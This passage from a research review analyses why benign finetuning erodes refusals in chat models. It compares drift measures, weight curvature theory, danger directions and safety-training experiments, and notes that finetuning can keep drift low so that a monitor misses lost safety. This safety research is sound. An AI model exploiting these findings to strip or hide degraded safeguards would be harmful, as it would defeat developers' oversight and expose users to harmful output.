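Finetuning Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and other subjects raised the share of 300 harmful requests that they fulfilled from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model. In the 3B model, the arrangement of harmful prompts' activations changed up to 2.27 times as much as that of harmless prompts' activations, with the peak in layer 23 of 36. In the 7B model, this ratio was between 1.25 and 1.50 in layers 15 to 19, but below 1 from layer 21 onwards. An average over all the layers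 could easily have hidden the larger change for harmful prompts.

After finetuning, a probe for harmful requests was still about 98% accurate in both models, but a probe for whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common answer. This is what one would expect if a model still detects harmful requests but no longer acts on that information.

The signed movement is harder to interpret. In the 7B model, activations for harmful prompts moved away from refusal in all five layers with a high CKA drift ratio. In the 3B model, they moved away from refusal in some layers and toward it in others, and the average movement was almost zero, even though safety fell by a similar amount in both models.

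Zhu and colleagues also compared individual prompts and found rank correlations of 0.475 (3B) and 0.277 (7B) between the movement and the increase in harmfulness. They conclude that prompts pushed further from refusal lost more safety. But they define movement away from refusal as negative, so a positive correlation would mean the opposite unless they reversed one of the signs. Even if their interpretation is right, the movement accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in ranks.

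Penalising movement along the safety direction worked better than this correlation might suggest. It returned the 3B model to 10.0% and brought the 7B model down to 11.3%, slightly below where it had started. The combination of lost safety and preserved reasoning may not be common, though. It did not appear in Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or Qwen2.5 14B, or in the 3B Qwen model with a different mathematics dataset.

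In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) adapted four chat models to mathematics and to programming, either by finetuning on example answers or by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Finetuning on examples often moved the harmful and harmless groups closer together, while reinforcement learning mostly left them where they were. Across the trained models, larger drops in the separation ratio tended to come with larger drops in refusals (correlation 0.81, 95% interval 0.54 to 0.92).

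This is probably the best evidence for any drift measure as a general diagnostic, since it covers several models and none of them had to be trained on harmful data. But the points all come from four base models, so they are not independent, and most come from training that was bound to produce more drift and more behavioural change than the rest. The sign of the correlation also differed for other traits (it was −0.95 for power-seeking), so someone monitoring a new trait would first have to find out whether more separation was good or bad.

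### More drift in a safe task than in a harmful one

*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against using the size of drift to measure lost safety. Several defences against harmful finetuning assume that a model stays safe as long as its activations stay close to the original ones. To test this, Lu and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. One run used 500 examples of a harmless task, judging whether film reviews are positive, with no restriction on drift. The other used 500 harmful examples and penalised the distance between the old and new activations in every layer.

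The harmless run drifted further than the harmful one. In the harmful run, the average distance stayed at about 35 between steps 120 and 480, while the share of harmful responses to 1,000 test prompts rose from 12% to 59%. With that many prompts, chance cannot explain the increase. The model therefore lost most of its safety while its total drift hardly changed. The same was true when distance between the weights was penalised instead.

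The change within the harmful run is stronger evidence than the comparison between the two runs. Benign finetuning can also damage refusals, so the harmless run is an example of safe drift only if that model was still safe. The harmful run was also unusual, because the penalty pushed training to restore harmful behaviour with as little drift as possible. Ordinary finetuning has no such penalty, so its total drift might still be a rough guide to lost safety. But the result shows that low drift doesn't prove a variant is safe, particularly if whoever finetuned it had a reason to hide the damage.

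Some evidence suggests that distance from the base model can also be misleading without a penalty. Elcock and colleagues found that activations kept moving further from the base model's even when some behaviours, such as flattering users, were partly returning to normal.

### What the guard models show

Guard models are language models that screen prompts or responses for harm. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, finetuned three of them on 2,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca. For one, WildGuard, the overall ASR on four public benchmarks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. The other two have results only from a much smaller test of 20 harmful prompts, which a keyword list judged. All the drift measures below come from the last layer:

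| Measure | Granite Guardian | LlamaGuard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, before and after | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
| Safety drift | 48.6 | 46.0 | 17.2 |
| CKA | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Distance between group averages | 12.2 → 0.0 | 12.3 → 10.0 | 11.0 → 7.9 |
| Fisher score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |

WildGuard's activations drifted least, but it still lost most of its refusals. Hossain and colleagues conclude from this and from Granite Guardian that CKA and the Fisher score predict safety better than the amount of drift does. The table gives little support for this conclusion. CKA is the same for WildGuard, which refused less after finetuning, and LlamaGuard, which refused more. WildGuard's Fisher score also increased, even though it refused less.

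Several of Granite Guardian's measures are exactly zero. The distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts is zero, and none of its 20 responses was a recognisable refusal or a harmful answer. This looks more like a broken model or a measurement error than a model that has lost only its safety. The refusal rates are also unreliable. WildGuard's fall from 35% to 5% is only a change from seven refusals to one out of 20 prompts, and guard models normally reply with labels such as "unsafe", which a search for refusal phrases could miss. Raw distances also can't be compared between models whose activations differ in scale.

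A comparison within WildGuard avoids most of these problems. Hossain and colleagues finetuned it again with a penalty on safety drift. The penalty barely reduced how far the last layer's activations moved within the supposed safety subspace (17.17 instead of 17.21), but the ASR was 3.6% instead of 17.1%, which is lower than before any finetuning.

### Direction and layer matter more than size

These results fit together if safety depends on where the activations move and in which layer. At any one layer, the total distance combines movement along the refusal direction with movement perpendicular to it:

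total² = (movement along the refusal direction)² + (perpendicular movement)²

Suppose a model's activations have drifted by 35 units, all perpendicular to the refusal direction. If further training moves them 5 units away from refusal while the perpendicular part shrinks to 34.6, the total drift is still 35. Those 5 units might be enough to stop the model refusing, but measuring total drift would not detect the change. Most movement also has little to do with refusal. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a movement of 35 units in a random direction typically has a component of only about 0.5 units along any particular direction.

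This explains how harmful behaviour could return while total drift stays constant, and why a harmless task can cause more drift than a harmful one. It also explains why penalising movement along the refusal direction alone can protect a model's safety while still letting it learn the new task. When total drift does track lost safety, it is probably because longer or more aggressive finetuning increases movement in most directions, including the refusal direction.

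Restricting the measure to a safety subspace helps only if the subspace is specific to safety. Hossain and colleagues used 32 directions, chosen partly for how much activations vary within the harmful and harmless groups, so movement in their subspace can reflect changes in topic or style. In some tests in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), the main directions of activation for harmful prompts overlapped more with those for mathematics problems than with those for another set of harmful prompts. An unsigned measure also can't show whether activations moved towards refusal or away from it, which may be why WildGuard's two variants had the same drift.

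A change in direction does not by itself show damage. Tsatsos found that safety directions can rotate by 35° while the base model's probes keep working. Avoiding the most damaging directions may also only limit the harm. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the attack success rate still rose above 52% after finetuning on the benign examples whose weight updates conflicted least with safety.

The layer matters because later layers can undo whatever happens in earlier ones. Lu and colleagues tested this by finetuning on data that was 10% harmful while holding the activations for a few harmful prompts close to their original values in a single layer. Holding them in layer 2 left 76.8% of test responses harmful, and holding them in layer 30 left 55.9%. Holding them in layer 32, the last, left only 5.8%. The model computes the score of each possible next token directly from the last layer's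 activation:

score of token t = h · wₜ

where wₜ is a fixed list of numbers for that token. If h stays the same at the end of a harmful prompt, so do the chances of every possible first token, and a response that opens with a refusal will usually continue as one. In layer 30, the same activation can still lead to a different answer, because two more layers come after it.

*Safety Anchor* does not show that drift is irrelevant, because its own defence works by limiting drift on harmful prompts in the one place where training cannot work around the limit. Zhu and colleagues found that training worked around their first limit in a 3B model. A penalty on seven layers almost eliminated movement along the safety direction in those layers, but the movement continued in later layers and safety did not recover. Safety recovered once they extended the penalty to 14 layers.

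### Why drift is not a property of the base model

Every drift measure compares the base model with a variant, so nobody can compute it until finetuning has begun. Developers therefore can't use it to choose between two base models, but it can help them diagnose a finished variant or serve as a warning during training.

While the damage is still small, drift could be a better early warning than the simpler test of sending harmful prompts to a checkpoint. In Asif and Amiri's run, ASR had risen from 7% to 11% by the first checkpoint after the start. With 100 test prompts, a difference of that size could easily be chance, but the activations had already moved measurably. However, a developer would need results from earlier variants to know how much drift is dangerous for that model. The warning may also come too late to help much. Elcock and colleagues doubt that stopping early would prevent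 most of the damage, because substantial changes in behaviour can appear by the time the model has learned its task.

A developer could use drift to test base models by giving each candidate the same short finetuning run and measuring how its activations change. Liu, Zhou and Wang used short standard runs this way to predict changes in ability. Testing whether this works for safety would take many more base models than the one to four in each of these studies. Drift would also have to predict the ASR of fully finetuned variants better than the ASR measured after the same short run does.

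Before any finetuning, Zhu and colleagues computed a direction in each base model that separates correct from incorrect reasoning, and compared it with the safety direction. The cosine between the two was negative from layer 10 onwards in the 3B model and from layer 4 onwards in the 7B model, averaging about −0.13. Training that improves reasoning would therefore tend to push activations slightly away from refusal. This cosine could be a useful predictor because it can be measured in the base model and suggests which kind of finetuning will reduce safety. But they measured it only in the two models that became less safe. If it is just as negative in Gemma, Ministral and the larger Qwen model, it cannot explain why those models responded differently.

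## Changes in the weights and why refusals break

Activations drift because finetuning changes the weights, so several groups have studied the weights to explain why refusals break so easily. Most of them suspect that refusals depend on a few directions in weight space, and that finetuning moves the model along these directions. If so, it might be possible to predict from the base model's weights how fragile its refusals are. But the theory still has gaps, and most of the experiments measure the damage only after finetuning.

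### Why random changes should be harmless

A model with eight billion weights is a single point in a space with eight billion dimensions, and finetuning moves this point by some amount Δθ. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ask why the move so often damages refusals when the finetuning data have nothing to do with safety. They define the safety loss as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal responses, such as refusals of harmful requests. For small moves,

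safety loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher matrix, describes how sensitive the probabilities of these responses are to movement in each direction. If the curvature in one direction is λ, moving a distance a that way costs ½λa². The formula has no term proportional to a because Springer and colleagues assume that the base model starts out with exactly the ideal responses, although an appendix relaxes this.

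If only d of the n directions have high curvature, a random change to the weights puts, on average, a fraction d/n of its squared length into them. With 1,000 such directions and eight billion weights, that fraction is one in eight million, so the safety loss would be negligible. Random changes do seem fairly harmless in practice. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work in which altering one particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while altering a random 3% had almost no effect.

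Finetuning therefore can't be moving the weights at random.

### How training could reach the sensitive directions

The simplest explanation is that the first finetuning step points partly along a sensitive direction. The distance moved along that direction then grows in proportion to training time t, and the safety loss grows with t². Springer and colleagues focus on a less obvious case, in which finetuning starts perpendicular to every sensitive direction and later bends towards them.

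Imagine a model with two weights, x and y, which both start at 0. Refusals depend only on y, with a safety loss of 50y². Finetuning tries to minimise −x − xy, so at each moment it increases x at a rate of 1 + y and y at a rate of x. At the start x is 0, so y isn't moving and the finetuning looks safe. As x grows, it starts to drag y along:

| Training time | x | y | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
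| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.0013 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.081 | 0.33 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by about 16 (2⁴). A defence that checked only the first step would not detect this loss.

For a real model, the movement in the early part of training is

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + (t²/2) H g + …

where g is the gradient of the finetuning loss at the start and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. In the example, g has no y component but Hg does.

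Springer and colleagues prove their result under three conditions. A few directions must account for nearly all of the curvature F, and g must have almost no component in these directions. Hg, however, must have a substantial one, with a size of at least γ once it is weighted by the curvature. The weighted distance moved in the sensitive directions is then at least about γt²/2. The safety loss is half the square of this distance, so it is at least about

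γ²t⁴ / 8

They call this the quartic law, and use it to explain why safety can seem to collapse suddenly after a quiet start.

The proof has a gap because it subtracts an error term that can grow with t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small (0.001 compared with 0.0001 at t = 0.1). As written, the guaranteed loss can therefore be negative early in training, where the law is supposed to hold. The law might still describe many models, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The proof also assumes infinitely small steps along the exact gradient, whereas real finetuning takes sizeable steps based on small batches of data. Even a perfect quartic law for log-probabilities wouldn't make ASR rise with t⁴, because a response changes from refusal to compliance only when compliance becomes more likely than refusal.

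The experiments test a simpler part of the theory. Springer and colleagues finetuned small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 chat models on seven datasets, and a judge model rated their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. They calculated an "Overlap Score" by putting the actual weight changes into the first formula. After full finetuning, this score was higher for harmful data and for bad medical or financial advice than for ordinary tasks. But it largely failed to flag 100 Alpaca examples chosen because their gradients resemble those of harmful examples, even though finetuning on them raised the Llama model's harmfulness rating from 1.11 to 3.70. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness.

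Not every finetuning run does damage. The Llama model's rating was practically unchanged, at 1.10, after LoRA training on dialogue summaries or on 100 mathematics problems. Springer and colleagues describe degradation as inevitable when their three conditions hold, but they didn't measure γ in any model, so it is unclear how often the conditions hold.

The paper presents the Overlap Score as a way to assess risk before deployment. The score needs no harmful test prompts, but it does need the finetuned model's weights. γ is more interesting as a forecast because it depends only on the base model, some ideal responses and the finetuning data. The paper treats the second-order calculation as requiring too much compute. However, γ requires only the product Hg, which standard software can compute without building H, so an estimate for one base model and one dataset may well be feasible.

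### Two models with three levels of safety training

*When Safety Routing Breaks* is the most useful experiment here for prediction because it compares base models that differ in how much safety training they have had. The researchers started with the released chat models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and trained two further versions of each to refuse harmful requests, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. All four further versions had an ASR of 0% on the 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues.

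They then finetuned all six models on 100 or 5,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, with five passes over the data. The ASRs are averages over two random seeds:

| Base model | Before | Full finetuning, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | Full finetuning, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
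| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

The two extra versions of Llama were indistinguishable by ASR before finetuning, but 26 points apart after full finetuning on 100 examples. This is unlikely to be chance, because other comparisons in the paper show gaps too. One, also with 100 random Alpaca examples, gives ASRs of 83.0% and 63.4%. With Dolly instead of Alpaca, the version with 256 safety examples was again less robust than the one with 10,000, by 6.5 points for Llama and 11.8 for Qwen. An ASR of 0% therefore doesn't show how far a model is from failing, only that the test found no failures.

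A lower starting ASR sometimes preceded a less safe model after finetuning. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, the safest Qwen variant came from the released model, the only one of the three that had complied with any harmful requests at the start. The variants from the other two, which had started with perfect scores, complied about twice as often. In all four full-finetuning comparisons with 100 examples, the version with 256 safety examples became the least safe of the three, although it had started safer than the released model. A small amount of extra safety training can evidently improve a model's score without making it more robust.

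However, the full finetuning was severe enough to lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%. The released Llama model fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Qwen fell less, from 74.3% to 69.7% and 50.6%. Llama scored 68.2% after LoRA training on 100 examples, so LoRA may have preserved more refusals partly because it changed the model less. In the much milder finetuning by Tan and colleagues, ASRs on plain harmful requests stayed near zero.

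Refusals did decline more than knowledge. When the researchers first trained the Llama model on science questions and then gave it the same 100 Alpaca examples, its accuracy on those questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%. Qwen's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 91.4%.

The collapse occurs with more than one kind of safety training and on more than one benchmark. A Llama model trained to refuse with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons of better and worse answers, went from 0% to 67.0% after finetuning on 100 examples. On StrongREJECT, the released model resisted 44.8% of requests. The version given extra training on 10,000 safety examples resisted 90.5%, but finetuning it on 100 harmless examples reduced that to 47.0%, erasing nearly all of the gain.

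### What happens in the last layer

*When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes that a finetuned model still recognises harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. Part of the evidence is a measure of *sharpness*. For each block of weights, the researchers computed a Fisher matrix from 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and took its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most sensitive direction. High sharpness means a small weight change in that direction can greatly alter the probability of refusing.

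Curvature was more concentrated for refusals than for science questions. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the total across the 64 leading directions for refusals and 27% for science questions. Safety training reduced the sharpness of refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After finetuning on 100 harmless examples, their sharpness fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

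This increase may be a symptom of lost refusals rather than their cause. Suppose a model chooses between refusing, with probability p, and complying. The gradient of log p with respect to the difference between the two options' scores is 1 − p. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the gradient grows from 0.01 to 0.10, and its square, which enters the Fisher matrix, grows a hundredfold. The model still refuses 90% of the time, and only its confidence has changed. Safety training would lower the measured sharpness for the same reason, especially since the 100 test prompts came from the safety training data.

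Low sharpness also did not guarantee that a model would stay robust after finetuning. The safety-trained Llama model had about a hundredth of the released model's sharpness, yet finetuning it on 100 harmless examples raised its ASR to 59.6%.

The researchers also tested causes directly, by copying activations from the safety-trained model into its finetuned variant. They measured a refusal margin, the score of the leading refusal token minus that of the leading compliance token at the start of the response:

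effect = (margin after copying − variant's margin) / (original model's margin − variant's margin)

Copying the last layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original margin. That activation determines the next-token scores, as in the defence of Lu and colleagues, so copying it would almost certainly restore most of the margin wherever the damage occurred. The results for earlier layers are more informative. Copying their activations had less effect, which suggests that late computation matters. In the variant, the refusal signal also kept rising through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended up higher.

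Ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals and bring the ASR back to 0% after finetuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after finetuning on 5,000. Ten examples are probably too few to teach a model from scratch which requests are harmful, so this supports the view that the model can still recognize them after finetuning. But the researchers tested the repaired models on general benchmarks, not on harmless requests that sound harmful, so some of the models may just have learned to refuse too much.

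Starting each response with "I'm sorry" also helped, without any training. It cut the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama variant with 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. These drops alone are weak evidence that safety training survived, because the pretrained-only Olmo 3 also refuses nearly everything after those words. The difference between the two variants is better evidence, because both had the same opening words and the same finetuning. The heavier safety training probably left an effect that the lighter training did not.

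A competing explanation is that a few unusual training examples cause most of the damage because their gradients conflict with safety. The researchers used two published methods to choose the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. The first method reduced the damage in all three Llama models but still left ASRs of 53% to 55%. The second reduced it in two models but raised the third's ASR from 63.4% to 70.6%. Avoiding gradient conflict therefore helps somewhat but doesn't make finetuning safe. This fits Springer and colleagues' warning about checking only the first step, although it doesn't show that curvature causes the rest of the damage.

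### Drift towards harmful models and back towards earlier training

If finetuning moves the weights in a consistent direction, tracking the weights during training should reveal it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked them in three chat models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7b-Chat. They first finetuned each model on harmful examples and used the change in its weights to define a "danger direction". Further safety training gave a "safety direction". They then finetuned the original models on 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly and measured how far the weights moved along each direction.

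In all six combinations of model and dataset, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction, while their movement along the safety direction stayed near zero or slightly below it. Safety did not fall in proportion to this drift towards danger. When Qwen3-8B was finetuned on Dolly, the drift grew from 0 to 6 while the safety score, from a model trained to rate responses, fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. The same amount of drift can therefore do little harm at one stage of training and severe harm at another, so a developer would have to know how much drift a model can tolerate. This tolerance also varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B's safety declined more evenly on Alpaca, with no clear phase in which drift did little harm.

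It is less certain that the direction represents danger. A model trained on harmful examples learns both to comply with harmful requests and to answer in the style of the examples. Finetuning on Alpaca or Dolly might cause only the second change. The danger direction also came from training on example answers, as in Alpaca and Dolly finetuning, while the safety direction came from DPO. This difference in training method alone could make ordinary finetuning look closer to the danger direction than to the safety direction. Wang and colleagues showed that adding the danger direction to the weights lowers safety, but that result doesn't identify which part of the direction is responsible.

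They had more success in predicting which training examples do damage. Their risk score compares the weight change that one example would cause with the two directions:

risk = alignment with the danger direction − alignment with the safety direction

They sampled five groups of 1,000 examples, from the highest scores to the lowest, and finetuned a separate model on each group. For Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly, the ASR ranged from 79.8% for the riskiest group to 4.7% for the least risky. Across two versions of the score, three models and two datasets, the ASR fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 tests. Scores computed on Llama-3.1-8B also ranked the groups correctly for Qwen3-8B, and vice versa.

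Wang and colleagues therefore make their forecast before finetuning, but it ranks datasets rather than base models. The ASRs for a single Llama model also range widely, so any prediction from the base model alone must leave out a lot.

Other theories explain the direction of drift by the order in which a model learned things. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, studies models that behave badly in general after learning to write insecure code, and interprets this as the erosion of earlier safety training. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) develops a similar idea geometrically. In its account, large early phases of training establish a model's dominant behaviour, safety training moves the model only a short way from there, and further finetuning lets it slide back. The paper defines a reversion direction, v_rev, that points towards the earlier behaviour.

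Although the theory is about training history, they measured the drift in activations. In their main experiment, the cosine between the drift and v_rev was 0.43 after a single update and 0.65 by step 20. Every measurement exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. This is an easy test to pass, because random directions in such large spaces are almost perpendicular to each other, and finetuning never moves activations at random. Comparing v_rev with other directions from the model's training history would be a stricter test.

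The intervention is more persuasive. Blocking movement along v_rev reduced harmful responses after 100 steps from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on the new task. Drift along v_rev therefore seems to cause part of the damage in that setting, though the researchers don't claim that v_rev is the only safety direction. Someone with access to an earlier checkpoint could presumably compute v_rev before finetuning, but prediction depends on how far a particular model will move along it, which we can't determine from the direction alone.

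### Whether safety has directions of its own

All of these accounts would be more useful if safety had its own region of weight space, since developers could then measure or protect it. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* presents the main evidence that it doesn't. For five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the researchers subtracted the pretrained model's weights from the released chat model's. Post-training changed the model most along the leading directions of this difference, which other researchers have used as a "safety subspace". They also tried a version of the subspace based on safety training alone.

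They finetuned the models on mathematics or on harmful examples, then kept only the part of the weight change that lay in the supposed safety subspace. For both mathematics and harmful behaviour, changes within this subspace were more effective than changes within random subspaces of the same size. A subspace specific to safety should have mattered more for harmful behaviour than for mathematics. The advantage over random subspaces was modest. With three quarters of the directions kept, the small Llama 3.2 model had a harmfulness rating of 3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for a random subspace.

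The researchers then finetuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the weight change that lay in the same subspace. Both harmfulness and mathematical ability fell. Removing these directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness no faster, so a developer couldn't use this subspace to remove the harmfulness and keep the mathematical ability.

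Finally, they compared the leading directions of different weight changes. If Q and R are sets of perpendicular directions of length 1, with k and m directions, then

overlap = sum of squared entries of QᵀR / min(k, m)

The overlap is 1 if the smaller set lies entirely within the space spanned by the larger and 0 if the two are perpendicular. All the changes overlapped more than random directions would. In the released chat models, the largest overlap was between the changes from mathematics and from harmful finetuning. In models given only safety training, it was between the changes from mathematics and from safety training. So the directions that change most seem to be useful for learning almost anything. This strengthens the doubt about Wang and colleagues' danger direction, since any finetuning may cause some of the drift towards it.

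The results don't rule out every kind of safety subspace. They concern the directions in which training moved the weights, while Springer and colleagues' theory concerns the directions in which refusals are sensitive to weight changes, and the two can differ. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that weight changes perpendicular to the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model quickly damaged safety. A defence that protects only the direction of safety training could therefore leave the most dangerous directions unprotected.

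Refusals could also share a sensitive direction with other skills, such as mathematics. Finetuning on mathematics would then damage refusals even without the curved path that Springer and colleagues describe. Their second condition requires the first step to avoid the sensitive directions almost completely. If ordinary tasks and safety training use overlapping directions, as these experiments suggest, many finetuning runs may fail that condition. The simpler t² explanation would then apply, and the damage would begin with the first step.

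### Which of these measurements could be forecasts

None of these studies tests whether a measurement taken before finetuning can distinguish base models whose variants turn out differently:

| Measurement | Available before finetuning? | What the studies tested |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature coupling, γ | Yes, given the finetuning data | Nobody measured it |
| Overlap Score | No | Differences between datasets, in two models |
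| Sharpness of refusals | Yes | Changes after safety training and after finetuning |
| Drift towards danger | No | Changes during training, in three models |
| Risk score for training examples | Yes, after several preparatory training runs | Rankings of data, including across models |
| Reversion direction, v_rev | Probably, with an earlier checkpoint | Drift along it, and the effect of blocking it |
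| Overlap between weight changes | No, since it needs the finetuned weights | Whether safety has a separate subspace |

Sharpness is the easiest to try, but the confidence problem would have to be solved first. Otherwise sharpness might only repeat information already in the probability of refusal. That probability is also worth testing as a predictor, because it can differ between models with the same ASR. At temperature 0, two models can both refuse every test prompt even if one refuses with a probability of 99.99% and the other with 80%.

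The six models in *When Safety Routing Breaks* offer a quick first test for any of these candidates. A useful measurement, taken before finetuning, should show that the Llama version with 256 safety examples is more fragile than the one with 10,000. It should also show that the released Qwen model is the safest starting point for LoRA training on 5,000 examples, despite its higher ASR. With only six models from two families, this test could rule out a poor predictor but would not be enough to validate one that passes.

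## Experiments that change the base model and then finetune it

The most direct way to learn which properties of a base model protect its finetuned variants is to build several base models that differ in one respect, finetune them all the same way, and compare the results. Released chat models don't allow this comparison, because a Llama and a Qwen model differ in architecture, pretraining data, safety training and much else. If the base models differ only in how many safety examples they were trained on, and one model's variant refuses more than another's, the extra examples probably caused the difference.

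Chang and colleagues found that repeating a pretraining run or reordering the safety examples changes a model's jailbreak success rate. Experiments that change the base model are expensive, so most seem to train only one model per condition. Small differences between conditions could therefore be due to chance.

### The number of safety examples

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) made four models by safety-training the pretrained-only Llama-2-7B with DPO on different amounts of data, from 22,500 to 65,600 examples from a public preference dataset. Each model complied with at most one of 100 AdvBench requests. They then finetuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The ASR rose to 33% in the model with the fewest safety examples and to 15% in the model with the most.

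With 100 prompts per model, that gap is about three standard errors, but its true size is unclear because two tables in the paper give 47% and 53% for the first model instead of 33%, and one gives 11% for the second. The models with 32,800 and 45,000 examples ended at 32% and 36%, so if 33% is correct, extra safety data made no difference until the largest set.

Perin and colleagues also tried other finetuning data and a second base model, Mistral-7B. The "obedience" data are ten examples meant to make a model follow every order. These are the ASRs after finetuning:

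| Base model | Finetuning data | 22,500 safety examples | 65,600 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | School mathematics | 47% | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 69% | 32% |
| Llama-2-7B | Obedience | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| Mistral-7B | School mathematics | 12% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | 80% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | Obedience | 48.3% | 36.6% |

More safety data helped in four of the six cases. The obedience results are averages of three runs, which sometimes varied widely. The Mistral model with 65,600 safety examples had ASRs of 68%, 0% and 42%. All four models had an ASR of 0% before finetuning, so their starting scores could not have predicted any of these differences.

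Hsiung and colleagues provide a broader test. They taught five models to follow instructions, once without safety data and once with 7,774 harmful prompts paired with safe answers from Llama-2-7b-Chat. They then finetuned both versions on 100 harmful examples, on Alpaca, or on SAMSum, a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. Each cell shows the share of harmful responses without safety training, then with it:

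| Base model | Before finetuning | After 100 harmful examples | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 63.3% → 3.3% | 75.3% → 64.0% | 55.3% → 32.3% | 55.7% → 29.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 71.0% → 9.0% | 82.3% → 73.3% | 49.7% → 38.0% | 85.0% → 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 70.3% → 20.7% | 85.0% → 86.3% | 76.3% → 65.7% | 75.0% → 71.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.3% → 8.3% | 86.3% → 89.7% | 78.3% → 63.0% | 85.0% → 52.3% |
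| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.0% → 11.0% | 72.3% → 74.0% | 76.0% → 71.3% | 63.7% → 46.0% |

Some of the benefit of safety training remained after benign finetuning in all five models, although most of it usually disappeared. In Llama-2-7B, for example, a gap of 60 percentage points shrank to 23 after finetuning on Alpaca and 26 after finetuning on SAMSum. After harmful finetuning, safety training still made the two Llama models safer, but the other three were, if anything, slightly less safe with it than without it.

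The amount of safety data therefore seems to affect how robust a model is after benign finetuning, which fits the earlier comparison of models trained on 256 and 10,000 safety examples. But it would be hard to use this amount to predict robustness, because developers rarely say how many safety examples they used, and 10,000 examples from one company may improve robustness more than 50,000 from another.

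### How much of the safety training survives in the weights

Perin and colleagues looked for a trace of this robustness in the weights. Let A be the change that safety training made to a weight matrix, and F the change that finetuning made afterwards. Let P be an operation that keeps only the part of a change lying in the k leading directions of A. They computed

R_align = ‖PA‖ / ‖A‖

R_ft = ‖P(A + F)‖ / ‖A + F‖

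and divided the second by the first. The result compares how prominent the main directions of safety training are after finetuning with how prominent they were before. With k = 10, it was 0.39 for the model with 22,500 safety examples and 0.56 for the one with 65,600. Models with a higher ratio generally lost less safety.

This ratio can't be used for forecasting, because computing F requires the finetuned model. It is also an imperfect measure of what finetuning has erased. Suppose the safety change has 12 units inside the leading directions and 9 units outside them. Its total length is 15, so R_align is 12/15 = 0.8. If finetuning adds 7 units outside and doesn't change the part inside, the total length becomes 20 and R_ft is 12/20 = 0.6. The ratio falls to 0.75 even though the main part of the safety training is intact.

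R_align by itself can be computed before finetuning if the developer has also released the weights from before safety training. The paper doesn't propose it as a predictor, but its values suggest it might be one. With k = 10, the most robust model had the lowest R_align (0.387). If the disputed ASR is 33%, R_align ranks all four models in the same order as their ASRs after finetuning, and if it is 53%, two models swap places. The correlation is 0.80 in the first case and 0.57 in the second, and neither is significant with only four models. It would take little compute to test on more models whether safety is more durable when safety training spreads its changes over many directions.

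The more persuasive experiment altered the base model's weights without any training. Perin and colleagues took the Llama model with 65,600 safety examples and exaggerated the leading part of its safety change:

W′ = W + 1.25 PA, with k = 6

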